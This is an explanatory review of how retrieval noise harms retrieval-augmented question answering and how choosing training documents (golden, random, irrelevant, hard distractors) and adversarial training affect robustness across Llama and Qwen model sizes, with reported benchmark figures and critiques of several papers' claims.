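# Document selection and adversarial training for robust retrieval-augmented generation, and how their gains change with model size

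## What is retrieval noise, and why train a model to withstand it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a language model receives each question along with documents fetched from a collection such as Wikipedia or a company's files. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. Without documents, a language model has to answer from its parameters, the numerical weights it acquired in training, which are harder to update or inspect than a document collection.

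The weak point of retrieval-augmented generation is the search, which can return text that does not help the model answer. This text is called retrieval noise, and a model that answers correctly on its own sometimes gives a wrong answer after receiving it. To reduce such errors, researchers train models on imperfect documents, using methods that range from very simple to elaborate.

### From question to answer

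To answer a question such as "Who founded the International Olympic Committee?", a RAG system needs a retriever, which searches a document collection, and a generator, the language model that writes the answer.

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built a retriever of the kind now in common use. They cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. A neural network turned every passage into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, once and in advance. A second network does the same to each question as it arrives. The dot product of the two vectors is the passage's score, and the retriever returns the k passages that score highest. Because the networks learn from pairs of questions and passages, they can match "bad guy" to "villain", which a search for shared words would miss. Tran, Dang and colleagues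 (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG, write the step in a general form. With q for the question, c₁ to c_N for the passages in the collection, E for the encoder and σ for the similarity score, it is

$$D = \operatorname{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q), E(c_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

The system then pastes the retrieved set D = {d₁, …, d_k} in front of the question. In the experiments of Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, the prompt opens with an instruction to answer in a short phrase and three worked examples. The top five passages follow, then the question. The generator writes its answer a one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens:

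$$G(a \mid q, D) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, D; \theta)$$

Here θ denotes the generator's parameters and a_{<t} the tokens already written. Suppose each word is one token and, given a good passage, the model assigns "Pierre" a probability of 0.9, "de" 0.99 and "Coubertin" 0.98. The full answer then has probability 0.87. A passage that names somebody else as the founder might cut the probability of "Pierre" to 0.4, which would lower that of the full answer to 0.39. The documents D appear in every factor, so a bad one can lower the probability of any token.

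The original RAG model had some protection against this. In one of its two versions, Lewis and colleagues ran the generator separately on each document and added up the results, weighting each by the retriever's probability for that document:

$$p(a \mid q) \approx \sum_{d \in D} p(d \mid q) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, d; \theta)$$

A document with a low retrieval score therefore had little influence. When all the passages are put in a single prompt, the weights no longer apply, and the generator has to distinguish good passages from bad ones by itself.

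Retrieved passages often don't contain the answer. On real search queries, the top five passages from Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever contained it 65.2 per cent of the time, against 42.9 per cent for BM25, an older method that matches words. Using the top 20 passages raised the new retriever's figure to 78.4 per cent, but each extra passage could also be a distracting one. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports settings in which the final answers got worse even though the prompt contained the correct answer more often. A model can also sometimes answer correctly when retrieval fails. Where no retrieved document contained the answer, Lewis and colleagues' system was still right 11.8 per cent of the time, drawing either on partial clues in the documents or on knowledge stored in its parameters.

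### Golden documents and three kinds of noise

A golden document is a retrieved document that contains the correct answer. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, proposed three categories for the other retrieved documents. Relevant noise is on topic but lacks the answer, irrelevant noise is off topic, and counterfactual noise is on topic and gives a wrong answer. Here are invented examples of each type for the Olympic question.

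| Document | Passage |
|---|---|
| Golden | The French educator Pierre de Coubertin founded the International Olympic Committee in Paris in June 1894. |
| Relevant noise | The International Olympic Committee has its seat in Lausanne. Its first president was the Greek writer Demetrios Vikelas. |
| Irrelevant noise | The common octopus has three hearts, and its blood is blue. |
| Counterfactual noise | The French educator William Penny Brookes founded the International Olympic Committee in Paris in June 1894. |

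The last passage looks odd to anyone who knows that Brookes was an English doctor. It follows the method of Fang and colleagues, who replaced the answer in a golden passage with a wrong name and left the rest unchanged. For relevant noise, they used the best-matching non-golden passage among ten retrieved for the question. For irrelevant noise, they used a passage retrieved for another question. *NOVA* (2026) keeps these three kinds of noise and subdivides relevant noise by whether a passage matches the question's entities, its relation or only its theme.

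### Scores and question sets

Two scores recur in this research, both from *SQuAD*, a reading-comprehension test by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016). Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 measures the overlap between the words in the answer and those in the reference. If the reference is "Pierre de Coubertin" and the model writes "Baron Pierre de Coubertin", EM is zero. Three of the model's four words are in the reference (a precision of 0.75), and all three reference words are in the model's answer (a recall of 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.75 × 1 / 1.75, or 0.86. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts.

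Exact match (EM) can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. People answering the SQuAD questions scored only 77.0 on EM, against 86.8 on F1, mostly because their answers differed from the reference answers by inessential words, as with "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough". A model that answered every question correctly but in full sentences could score close to zero.

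Ding and colleagues tested their models on four sets of questions. Natural Questions (NQ) contains real Google queries, with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia articles. WebQuestions takes its questions from Google's search suggestions, and its answers are entries in Freebase, a database of facts. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) has 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from more than one document.

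One HotpotQA question asks for the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone musician who died shortly before the group's album "Apple" came out. One paragraph identifies the singer Andrew Wood, and another links Wood to the band Malfunkshun. Only the second paragraph contains the answer, so it alone would count as golden, even though answering the question also requires the first. Ding and colleagues class TriviaQA as "multi-hop" too, meaning that its questions need several documents. That label is doubtful, since Yang and colleagues observe that a few nearby sentences in one paragraph are enough to answer most of them.

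The sets also differ greatly in size. Ding and colleagues evaluated on 8,757 questions from NQ, 8,837 from TriviaQA and 7,405 from HotpotQA, but only 278 from WebQuestions. Each WebQuestions question is worth 0.36 points of the EM score, so a one-point gap between two methods is a difference of about three questions.

### How much harm noise does

*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as robust to retrieval if relevant context improves its performance and irrelevant context does not lower it below what the model achieves without documents. The paper's opening example shows a model failing the second condition. Llama-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, correctly answered who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital* when it had no documents. It answered incorrectly after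 receiving a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character called Cooper Barrett.

To see how common such failures are, Yoran and colleagues tested the model on NQ and four sets of multi-step questions. The steps are explicit in 2WikiMQA and Bamboogle but implicit in StrategyQA and Fermi. StrategyQA asks, for example, "Can Arnold Schwarzenegger deadlift an adult Black rhinoceros?", and Fermi asks for an estimate of how many high fives LeBron James has exchanged. The model had no special training, only a few worked examples in its prompt. It received no passage, the top Google result, or a "random" passage, which was the top result for a different question and therefore irrelevant noise as defined above. On the multi-step sets, it received a new passage for each intermediate question. The table gives the scores under two prompts, one whose worked examples included passages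 of mixed quality and one whose examples had no passages.

| Question set | No passage | Top result (examples with passages) | Random (examples with passages) | Top result (examples without) | Random (examples without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 29.6 | 40.6 | 22.0 | 41.0 | 28.2 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 27.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 26.3 | 68.0 | 39.5 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 52.7 | 62.1 | 58.4 |
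| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.6 | 13.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 |

Random passages lowered the score on all five sets under both prompts. The top Google result raised the score on three sets but lowered it on StrategyQA and Fermi, so even results from a strong search engine can lower a model's score. Fermi is weak evidence for this, because the top result lowered the score by 0.2 to 2.5 points on 286 questions across the four prompts that Yoran and colleagues tried. On StrategyQA, it lowered the score by 1.8 to 6.0 points on 500 questions.

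The size of the damage also depends heavily on the prompt. Random passages lowered scores by an average of 14.0 points when the worked examples included passages and 5.4 when they did not. Yoran and colleagues suggest that including passages in the examples leads the model to rely too much on whatever it retrieves.

Copying explains only part of the harm. Among the NQ errors the researchers examined, the wrong answer appeared in the passage 77 per cent of the time when the passage was a low-ranked search result, but only 37 per cent of the time when it was random. On the multi-step sets, random passages often kept the model from reaching an answer. On 2WikiMQA, it reached no answer within five steps for 37.0 per cent of questions, compared with 0.4 per cent when given the top Google result. Some of the apparent harm was also due to scoring. When the researchers checked the apparent NQ failures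 with low-ranked passages by hand, 34 per cent were acceptable answers that EM had marked wrong.

Fang and colleagues tested an easier case, in which the models always had a golden document alongside the noise. Llama-2-7B scored 51.8 EM with the golden document alone. Adding irrelevant noise lowered its score by 8.9 points, relevant noise by 12.1 and counterfactual noise by 13.4. For Llama-2-70B, the losses were 1.4, 5.2 and 8.3. Greater size nearly removed the effect of irrelevant noise but helped much less against counterfactual noise, which contains wrong answers. The 13-billion-parameter model lost 7.8 points to counterfactual noise, slightly less than the 70B model.

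Larger size also protected models less when no golden document was present. Yoran and colleagues found that on NQ, with random passages and mixed-quality examples, Llama-2-70B lost 7.4 points and Llama-2-13B lost 7.6. Without a golden document, a model can't find the right answer in its prompt and has to rely on the knowledge in its parameters despite the passages it was given.

Newer models have the same problem. *FIDES* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B lost 12.8 points on PopQA, another set of factual questions, when 50 per cent of the documents were random and irrelevant. In *URAG* (2026), adding ten random documents to ten retrieved ones sharply reduced the accuracy of most RAG methods on two of three tests. The exception was a test where the underlying model already did well without retrieval. Results with random documents need careful reading, because an earlier paper, *The Power of Noise*,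 found that they can raise accuracy. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) re-examined that effect and found that it depends on the model and the prompt format, and weakens or disappears in some set-ups.

### Why training is a candidate remedy

One alternative is to filter out bad passages. Yoran and colleagues tried this by discarding a passage if a small model judged that it did not support the answer. With mixed-quality examples in the prompt, the filter raised the NQ score with random passages from 22.0 to 29.4, almost the level without retrieval. This satisfied the second half of their definition, but the filter worked against the first half by also discarding good evidence. On 2WikiMQA with the top Google result, the score fell from 53.1 to 39.0.

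Training aims at both halves. Its basic form is supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer takes an existing model and continues its training on examples with known answers. Each example here consists of documents, a question and a reference answer, and the training adjusts the parameters θ to make that answer more probable. The quantity it reduces is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens:

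$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, D; \theta)$$

The hypothetical probabilities given earlier for "Pierre de Coubertin" produce a loss of 0.05 with the good passage and 0.32 with the misleading one. When a training example pairs the misleading passage with the correct answer, the model can reduce the loss only by letting the passage influence its answer less. Language models do not ordinarily train on retrieved passages, so Yoran and colleagues expected some brittleness and thought training with some bad passages was a plausible remedy.

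A developer can fill the training examples with golden, top-ranked or irrelevant documents, or a mixture, and can add terms to the loss that penalise a model for doing worse with some documents than with others. More elaborate methods require more data preparation, computation and tuning. Ding and colleagues tested successive Llama and Qwen models to see whether this extra effort remains worthwhile as models improve, and found that the benefit drops off steeply.

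## Which documents should the model see in training?

Several research groups have found that models usually did better when some or all of their training documents were imperfect than when all of them were golden. The experiments agree much less on how imperfect the documents should be, partly because researchers use "random document" to mean three different things.

### Six recipes for one question

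In an invented example, a retriever returns 20 passages for the question "Who founded the International Olympic Committee?", the same number that Ding and colleagues retrieved for each training question. The first passage is about the committee's seat in Lausanne, the third is the one that names Coubertin, and the last describes the marathon at the 1896 Games. The table shows which passage would accompany the question under each recipe that Ding and colleagues compared. Under every recipe, the model has to learn to write "Pierre de Coubertin".

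| Recipe | Passage beside the question | If none of the 20 contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Golden only (RALM) | Coubertin | The question leaves the training set |
| Golden with fallback | Coubertin | The first passage |
| Top-1 | Lausanne | The first passage |
| Random document | Any of the 20 | Any of the 20 |
| Irrelevant | Octopus, from another question's list | The same |
| RetRobust mixture | Lausanne, marathon or octopus | The same three options |

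Training on golden documents teaches a model to find an answer in a passage and state it briefly, but gives it no practice with passages that lack the answer. In the earlier hypothetical example, the loss with the good passage was only 0.05, so training on it would barely change the model. The easiest way to reduce the loss further is to rely more on the passage, which would make the model more likely to answer wrongly when a passage names Brookes as the founder.

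Dropping the questions that have no golden document makes this worse, because it removes the cases in which retrieval failed. It may also remove a lot of data. Ding and colleagues used the retriever Contriever, whose top ten passages contained the answer for only 61 per cent of NQ questions when Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) tested it in *The Power of Noise*. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, dropping these questions instead of using a fallback lowered average EM by 3.7 points on Llama-2-7B and 4.7 points on Llama-3-8B. The fallback both keeps the training set whole and adds some passages without an answer, so the gap could come from either or both.

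Top-1 training gives the model the retriever's highest-rated passage, whether or not it helps. In Cuconasu and colleagues' test, Contriever's first passage contained the answer 25 per cent of the time. If the training questions are similar, the model has to answer despite an unhelpful passage in about three quarters of the NQ examples. Training on random documents adds lower-ranked passages, which are usually even less relevant. Both methods still include some golden passages, so the model can also learn to use a passage when it helps.

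Irrelevant passages remove that possibility. Since the octopus passage never helps, the model can lower its loss only by answering from its parameters, and a model that learned this too thoroughly would ignore good passages as well. Any passage that lacks the answer can also teach the model to guess. If the model doesn't know who founded the committee, training rewards it for stating a name without evidence. Yoran and colleagues tried to limit this by removing NQ questions that a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 could not answer. This helps only partly, because a much smaller model may not know everything that GPT-3 knows.

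### RetRobust

Yoran and colleagues designed RetRobust to teach both habits, using good passages and disregarding bad ones. For each question, they chose with equal probability between the top Google result, a low-ranked result (at rank 9.3 on average) and the top result for a different question. Over many examples, the model therefore minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta; d_{\text{top}}) + \mathcal{L}(\theta; d_{\text{low}}) + \mathcal{L}(\theta; d_{\text{other}})\right]$$

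where each term is the ordinary loss with the passage shown.

Yoran and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B separately on three small sets of questions, with 1,000 from NQ, 500 from 2WikiMQA and 414 from StrategyQA. No run took longer than three and a half hours on a single graphics processor. GPT-3 wrote the intermediate questions and answers needed for the multi-step questions. For 2WikiMQA, they kept only solutions that contained the known intermediate answers. For StrategyQA, they kept a solution only if five attempts all led to the correct answer. In a manual check of 50 solutions per set, more than 95 per cent were correct for 2WikiMQA and about 90 per cent for StrategyQA.

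To find out what the mixture contributed, they also trained one version of the model without passages and one with only the top results. The table gives average scores over three training runs.

| Question set | Passage at test time | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | None | 34.1 | – | – |
| NQ | Top result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
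| NQ | Low-ranked | 37.0 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| NQ | Another question's | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA | None | 42.2 | – | – |
| 2WikiMQA | Top result | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| 2WikiMQA | Low-ranked | 40.8 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| 2WikiMQA | Another question's | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA | None | 69.8 | – | – |
| StrategyQA | Top result | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| StrategyQA | Low-ranked | 66.6 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
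| StrategyQA | Another question's | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

When the prompt contained another question's passage, the mixture-trained model came within 0.6 points of the score without passages on all three sets. This nearly meets Yoran and colleagues' definition of robustness, which is that irrelevant text should do no harm.

Most of the mixture's advantage over top-1 training appears when the model is tested with another question's passage. Averaged over the three sets, the mixture was ahead by 3.2 points in that condition, by 0.4 with a low-ranked result and by 0.2 with the top result. Ding and colleagues, whose results are discussed later, always test with the five highest-ranked passages, so a mixture has little room to beat top-1 training in their tests, whatever the model.

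Training on the mixture of passages beat top-1 training on one of two new tasks. Yoran and colleagues trained more models on 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA together and tested them on Bamboogle and Fermi. On Bamboogle with irrelevant passages, the model trained on the mixture scored 43.6, compared with 38.4 for top-1 training and 29.8 for training without passages. On Fermi, the mixture (27.6) and top-1 training (27.9) scored about the same. The Bamboogle test used only 120 questions, so the size of the gap there is uncertain.

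Training also made up for some of the difference in model size. Given the top retrieved result on NQ, the trained 13B model scored 45.7, while Llama-2-70B without this training scored 42.4 in the best of several set-ups. When the passages were irrelevant, the 70B model could still do better if a filter removed them (38.2 against 33.8), because it already knew more answers.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-RAG*, applied a similar mixture to newer and larger models. Their training examples contained relevant documents, distracting documents or no documents. Before this training, retrieval lowered Llama-3-70B's scores on three of four question sets, by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, 3.7 on EntityQuestions and 4.2 on TriviaQA. Afterwards, retrieval raised its scores on all four, by between 0.5 and 14.2 points. The training also improved the model's answers without documents, so familiarity with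 the question format explains part of the higher scores, but it does not readily explain why retrieval began to help. The result shows that a 70B model can gain from training on mixed documents. Whether it needs this particular mixture is unclear, because Luo and colleagues did not compare it with simpler recipes.

### Distractors beside the golden document

In RetRobust, a training passage is either good or bad, but at answer time a model usually receives several passages at once and has to pick out the useful one. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B for this task by putting four distractors, documents without information relevant to the answer, beside each golden document. For some questions, they left out the golden document. GPT-4 wrote a chain of reasoning for each reference answer, with a quotation from the golden document, and the model learned to write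 the reasoning before the answer.

Zhang and colleagues had in mind a model that answers questions about a fixed collection, such as a company's files. Training without the golden document also forces such a model to memorise the answer, which helps later because the test draws on the same collection. Memorised answers would be less useful in a system that has to answer questions about new documents.

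On HotpotQA, the RAFT model scored 35.28, while a model that was trained only on questions and answers, and given documents only at test time, scored 4.41. The corresponding scores were 74.00 and 42.59 on programming questions about HuggingFace, a library of AI models, and 73.30 and 71.6 on yes-or-no questions about biomedical research. Distractors account for only part of these differences, because the weaker model had trained without any documents, relevant or distracting, and RAFT also benefited from written reasoning. Without that reasoning, its HotpotQA score fell to 25.62.

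Two further experiments by Zhang and colleagues better isolate the effect of document choice. In the first, they varied the number of distractors and tested every model with the top three retrieved passages. Training with the golden document alone gave poor results. The best number of distractors was three on NQ, two on TriviaQA and one on HotpotQA, although they used four in their main experiments. In the second, they varied the share of questions that kept the golden document. The best share was 40, 60 or 100 per cent, depending on the question set, so leaving out some golden documents helped on some sets but not others.

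*An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought*, a follow-up to RAFT (2024), illustrates how loosely researchers define a distractor. It uses four distractors per question, drawn from the documents the dataset lists for that question or, if the dataset lists only one, from other questions. A model might therefore have to reject the Lausanne passage in one dataset and the octopus passage, which is much easier to reject, in another.

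### Training on the most distracting passages

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured that difference in difficulty. They gave a model a question q and one passage p that did not contain the answer, with the instruction to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage was no help. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

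Suppose a model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.9 after reading the octopus passage and 0.05 after reading that Brookes founded the committee. The distracting effects are then 0.1 and 0.95. The measure also counts a correct answer from memory as distraction, so Amiraz and colleagues used it mainly to rank passages for the same question. It works poorly for models that do not follow the instruction, such as Falcon-3-3B, which often answered regardless of the passage.

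The same passages tended to distract all seven models, which ranged from 3 to 70 billion parameters, with rank correlations between models of 0.47 to 0.76. Passages near the top of the search results were the most distracting, and adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, made those in the top five more distracting. Better search thus leaves fewer bad passages, but the remaining ones are harder for the model to reject.

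To find still harder passages, Amiraz and colleagues modified the search by subtracting the answer's vector from the question's, which favours passages that are on topic but far from the answer. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of passage: those that covered a related topic, described a hypothetical situation with a different answer, denied a wrong answer, or presented a wrong answer as uncertain. For the Olympic question, a denial might read "It is a common misconception that William Penny Brookes founded the committee", which is true but shows the model a wrong name. Search with a reranker was the best single source of distracting passages, but another method produced a more distracting one for about 48 per cent of questions.

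Hard distractors lowered accuracy even when the golden passage was also present. Llama-3.1-8B answered 80.6 per cent of NQ questions correctly with the golden passage alone, 80.1 per cent with a weak distractor added (a distracting effect below 0.2) and 73.9 per cent with a hard distractor added (above 0.8). Llama-3.3-70B scored 81.1, 80.1 and 75.2 per cent under the same conditions.

Amiraz and colleagues then built three training sets from 800 NQ questions, with five passages per question. The first used the top search results and the second used reranked results. In the third, "hard" set, half the examples combined a relevant passage with the four most distracting ones, and the other half contained only distracting passages. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the reference answer.

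| Model | Training passages | NQ | PopQA | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | No training | 37.9 | 35.9 | 67.8 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Search | 40.7 | 40.1 | 67.6 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reranked | 39.7 | 39.1 | 64.7 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Hard | 42.8 | 43.2 | 74.5 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No training | 40.3 | 39.3 | 73.5 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Search | 46.9 | 49.5 | 78.7 | 48.0 |
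| Llama-3.1-8B | Reranked | 47.0 | 51.2 | 79.4 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hard | 49.4 | 50.4 | 82.0 | 51.0 |

Training on hard passages instead of ordinary search results raised scores by an average of 4.9 points for the 3B model and 2.4 points for the 8B model. The smaller gain is consistent with the idea that better models benefit less from hard passages, but the two models also come from different releases and were trained with different settings.

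Most of the gain came from questions without a relevant passage. On those NQ questions, the 8B model scored 32.0 after hard training and 21.0 after training on search results. On questions with a relevant passage, it scored slightly lower after hard training, 59.8 against 62.4. The cause is unclear because half the hard examples had no relevant passage, while the published accuracies imply a proportion of only about 31 per cent in the test cases built from search or reranked results. If the training sets had similar proportions, the hard set trained the models more on answering from memory, as well as on harder passages. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with equal proportions.

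### Three meanings of "random document"

Random documents appear in three influential papers on retrieval noise, but they come from different places.

| Paper | Source of the "random" document | Can it contain the answer? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | The list retrieved for the same question | Yes | Training |
| Yoran and colleagues | The top result for another question | Hardly ever | Training and testing |
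| Cuconasu and colleagues | The whole collection of 21 million passages | Hardly ever | Prompt at answer time |

In the Olympic example, Ding and colleagues might draw the Lausanne passage or even the Coubertin one. Yoran and colleagues would draw something like the octopus passage, which Ding and colleagues call irrelevant. Cuconasu and colleagues would also draw an unrelated passage, but they trained no model on it.

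Good results with random documents in one of these papers are therefore weak evidence for the claims in another. Ding and colleagues found that random documents make good training material, but their random documents came from text that a retriever had already selected as relevant.

### Can unrelated text in the prompt help?

Cuconasu and colleagues reported that unrelated passages can improve answers without any training. Their prompts gave any other passages first, then the golden passage, then the question. Llama-2-7B answered 56.4 per cent of questions correctly with the golden passage alone. Adding one on-topic passage without the answer reduced this to 42.8 per cent. Adding one unrelated passage reduced it to 48.6 per cent, but adding 14 raised it to 58.6 per cent.

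The effect varied with the model and the arrangement of the passages. Four unrelated passages raised the score of MPT, another 7B model, from 21.5 to 29.3, while eight lowered Falcon-7B's from 43.3 to 37.0. When the golden passage was farthest from the question, 14 unrelated passages cut Llama-2's score to 35.3. In a more realistic test with four retrieved passages and no guaranteed golden one, adding 15 unrelated passages raised Llama-2's score from 18.7 to 25.3, a relative gain of 35 per cent that is the paper's headline figure. Adding Reddit posts or strings of random words also helped. Cuconasu and colleagues tentatively suggested that extra text might stop the model from concentrating its attention on too few words.

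*The Powerless Noise*, a replication published in July 2026, suggests that the gain came from how the original study prompted the models and limited their responses. The original prompt told the model to answer in at most five tokens and to write "NO-RES" if the documents did not contain an answer. The software cut off every response after 15 tokens, and the researchers did not use the chat format in which the models had learned to follow instructions. The replication first reproduced the original gain, from 56.5 to 58.7 per cent for Llama-2. It then introduced the chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the five-token and "NO-RES" instructions. The table compares the percentage of correct answers with the golden passage alone and with 14 unrelated passages added. The replication ran all five models at 16-bit precision, whereas the original study compressed its models to 4 bits.

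| Model | Original prompt, golden alone | Original prompt, 14 added | Revised prompt, golden alone | Revised prompt, 14 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3-7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

Llama-3-8B gained so much under the original prompt because extra passages made malformed output less common. With the golden passage alone, 73.6 per cent of its responses contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, where the answer should have been. Under the revised prompt, no model gained from 14 unrelated passages.

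Adding unrelated text still raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 2.2 points with a reworded prompt that let the model say it was unsure. But the other four models lost accuracy under that prompt, so there is little reason to add unrelated text to a well-designed system.

### Replacing golden documents with random ones

The replication does not undermine Ding and colleagues' use of random documents in training, which has to be tested separately. They trained models with three documents per question and replaced the golden documents one at a time with random documents from the same question's list. The table shows average scores on the four question sets and includes the scores for training on a single document.

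| Training documents | Llama-2-7B EM | Llama-2-7B F1 | Llama-3-8B EM | Llama-3-8B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 golden | 42.01 | 52.58 | 45.51 | 56.88 |
| 2 golden, 1 random | 42.46 | 53.25 | 45.78 | 57.24 |
| 1 golden, 2 random | 43.01 | 53.71 | 46.35 | 57.71 |
| 3 random | 43.76 | 54.56 | 47.01 | 58.40 |
| 1 golden | 39.34 | 51.49 | 46.01 | 56.71 |
| 1 random | 41.07 | 53.10 | 48.30 | 58.92 |

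Each replacement raised EM on all four question sets for both models. The total gains were modest, averaging 1.75 points of EM for Llama-2-7B and 1.50 for Llama-3-8B. Ding and colleagues report a 4-point F1 gain for Llama-2-7B on NQ, but the scores in their table show a gain of 1.4.

The paper summarises the result as "more random docs lead to better performance". The three-document experiment supports the narrower conclusion that, for a fixed number of documents, random ones are better than golden ones. Increasing the number of random documents from one to three raised Llama-2-7B's average EM by 2.7 points but lowered Llama-3-8B's by 1.3.

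Much of that contrast comes from TriviaQA, where training with three random documents instead of one raised Llama-2-7B's EM by 5.1 points but its F1 by only 0.9. For Llama-3-8B, EM fell by 4.4 points and F1 by 0.8. Exact matches changed much more than word overlap, which suggests that the models mostly worded their answers differently. On WebQuestions, the single-document models' scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 278, but the three-document models' scores do not. Ding and colleagues may have evaluated the two groups differently, which is another reason to compare them cautiously.

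Ding and colleagues also tracked F1 during training. Models trained with random documents reached their best score in fewer steps than those trained with golden ones, and that score was 2 to 3 points higher. In the final results, the gap is about that size on NQ (2.0 points for Llama-2-7B and 2.3 for Llama-3-8B) but much smaller on HotpotQA (0.3 and 0.7). Faster training would be a practical advantage, especially since nobody has to identify which passages contain the answer when using random documents.

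### Do random documents work because they resemble the test?

One explanation for these results is that a model does best when its training documents resemble those it will receive later. A retriever's list contains a few useful passages among many that are merely on topic. A random draw from the list reproduces that mixture better than golden documents, which are all useful, or irrelevant ones, which are all off topic.

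Amiraz and colleagues found that their models generally scored highest on test cases built in the same way as their training examples. In Ding and colleagues' main comparison, training on random documents from the retriever's list gave a higher average EM than training on irrelevant ones, by 1.25 points for Llama-2-7B and 2.43 for Llama-3-8B, although two thirds of the Llama-3 gain came from the small WebQuestions set. Top-1 documents did slightly better than random ones for both models. In Yoran and colleagues' experiment, training on top results worked about as well as training on the mixture, except when the test passages were irrelevant.

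This explanation fits the results on the number of documents less well. Three random documents should have worked better than one, because they resemble a five-passage prompt more closely. They did work better for Llama-2-7B, but not for Llama-3-8B, even on F1, which is less sensitive to wording. Zhang and colleagues' results are also hard to explain this way, because they always tested with three passages, but the best number of distractors differed between question sets.

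Resemblance to the search results seen at test time doesn't explain how well irrelevant documents work in training. A passage about octopuses resembles the search results for an Olympics question less than a golden passage does. Yet in Ding and colleagues' comparison, training with irrelevant documents worked about as well as training with golden ones, with an average EM of 39.82 against 39.34 for Llama-2-7B and 45.87 against 46.01 for Llama-3-8B. Training with passages that lack the answer may therefore help even if the passages are unrealistic. Resemblance also doesn't explain why the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, did better with golden documents than with random ones, since it faced the same kind of test as the larger models.

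## How does adversarial training with documents work?

Adversarial training chooses training documents based on the model's current weaknesses, whereas a document selection strategy fixes them in advance. It finds the documents that give the model the highest loss, or generates new ones that raise the loss, and trains the model on those. RAAT and ATM both work this way. A related method, the variance penalty, increases the loss when the model does better with some kinds of document than with others.

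### The min-max idea

The usual formula comes from research on images. A classifier that recognises a picture may mislabel it after a change too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem of preventing this as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

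where x is an image, y its correct label, δ a change to the image and S the set of changes that an attacker may make. The inner maximisation finds the allowed change that raises the loss L the most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the changed image. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no change in S will fool the model, but this guarantee doesn't extend to changes outside S.

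Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. This is in slight tension with Ding and colleagues' finding that stronger language models gain less from this kind of training, although small changes to pixels and misleading documents may have little in common.

With documents, S becomes a set of document conditions. RAAT has only four, so it can try them all and find the exact maximum. In ATM, S contains anything a second language model might write, so the search can only approximate the maximum.

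RAAT most closely resembles a method that *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested on images and text. The method divides the training examples into known groups and minimises the average loss of the worst-performing group. One task was to judge whether two sentences contradict each other. Contradictory pairs often contain words such as "never", so a model can learn to rely on these words and then fail on contradictions without them.

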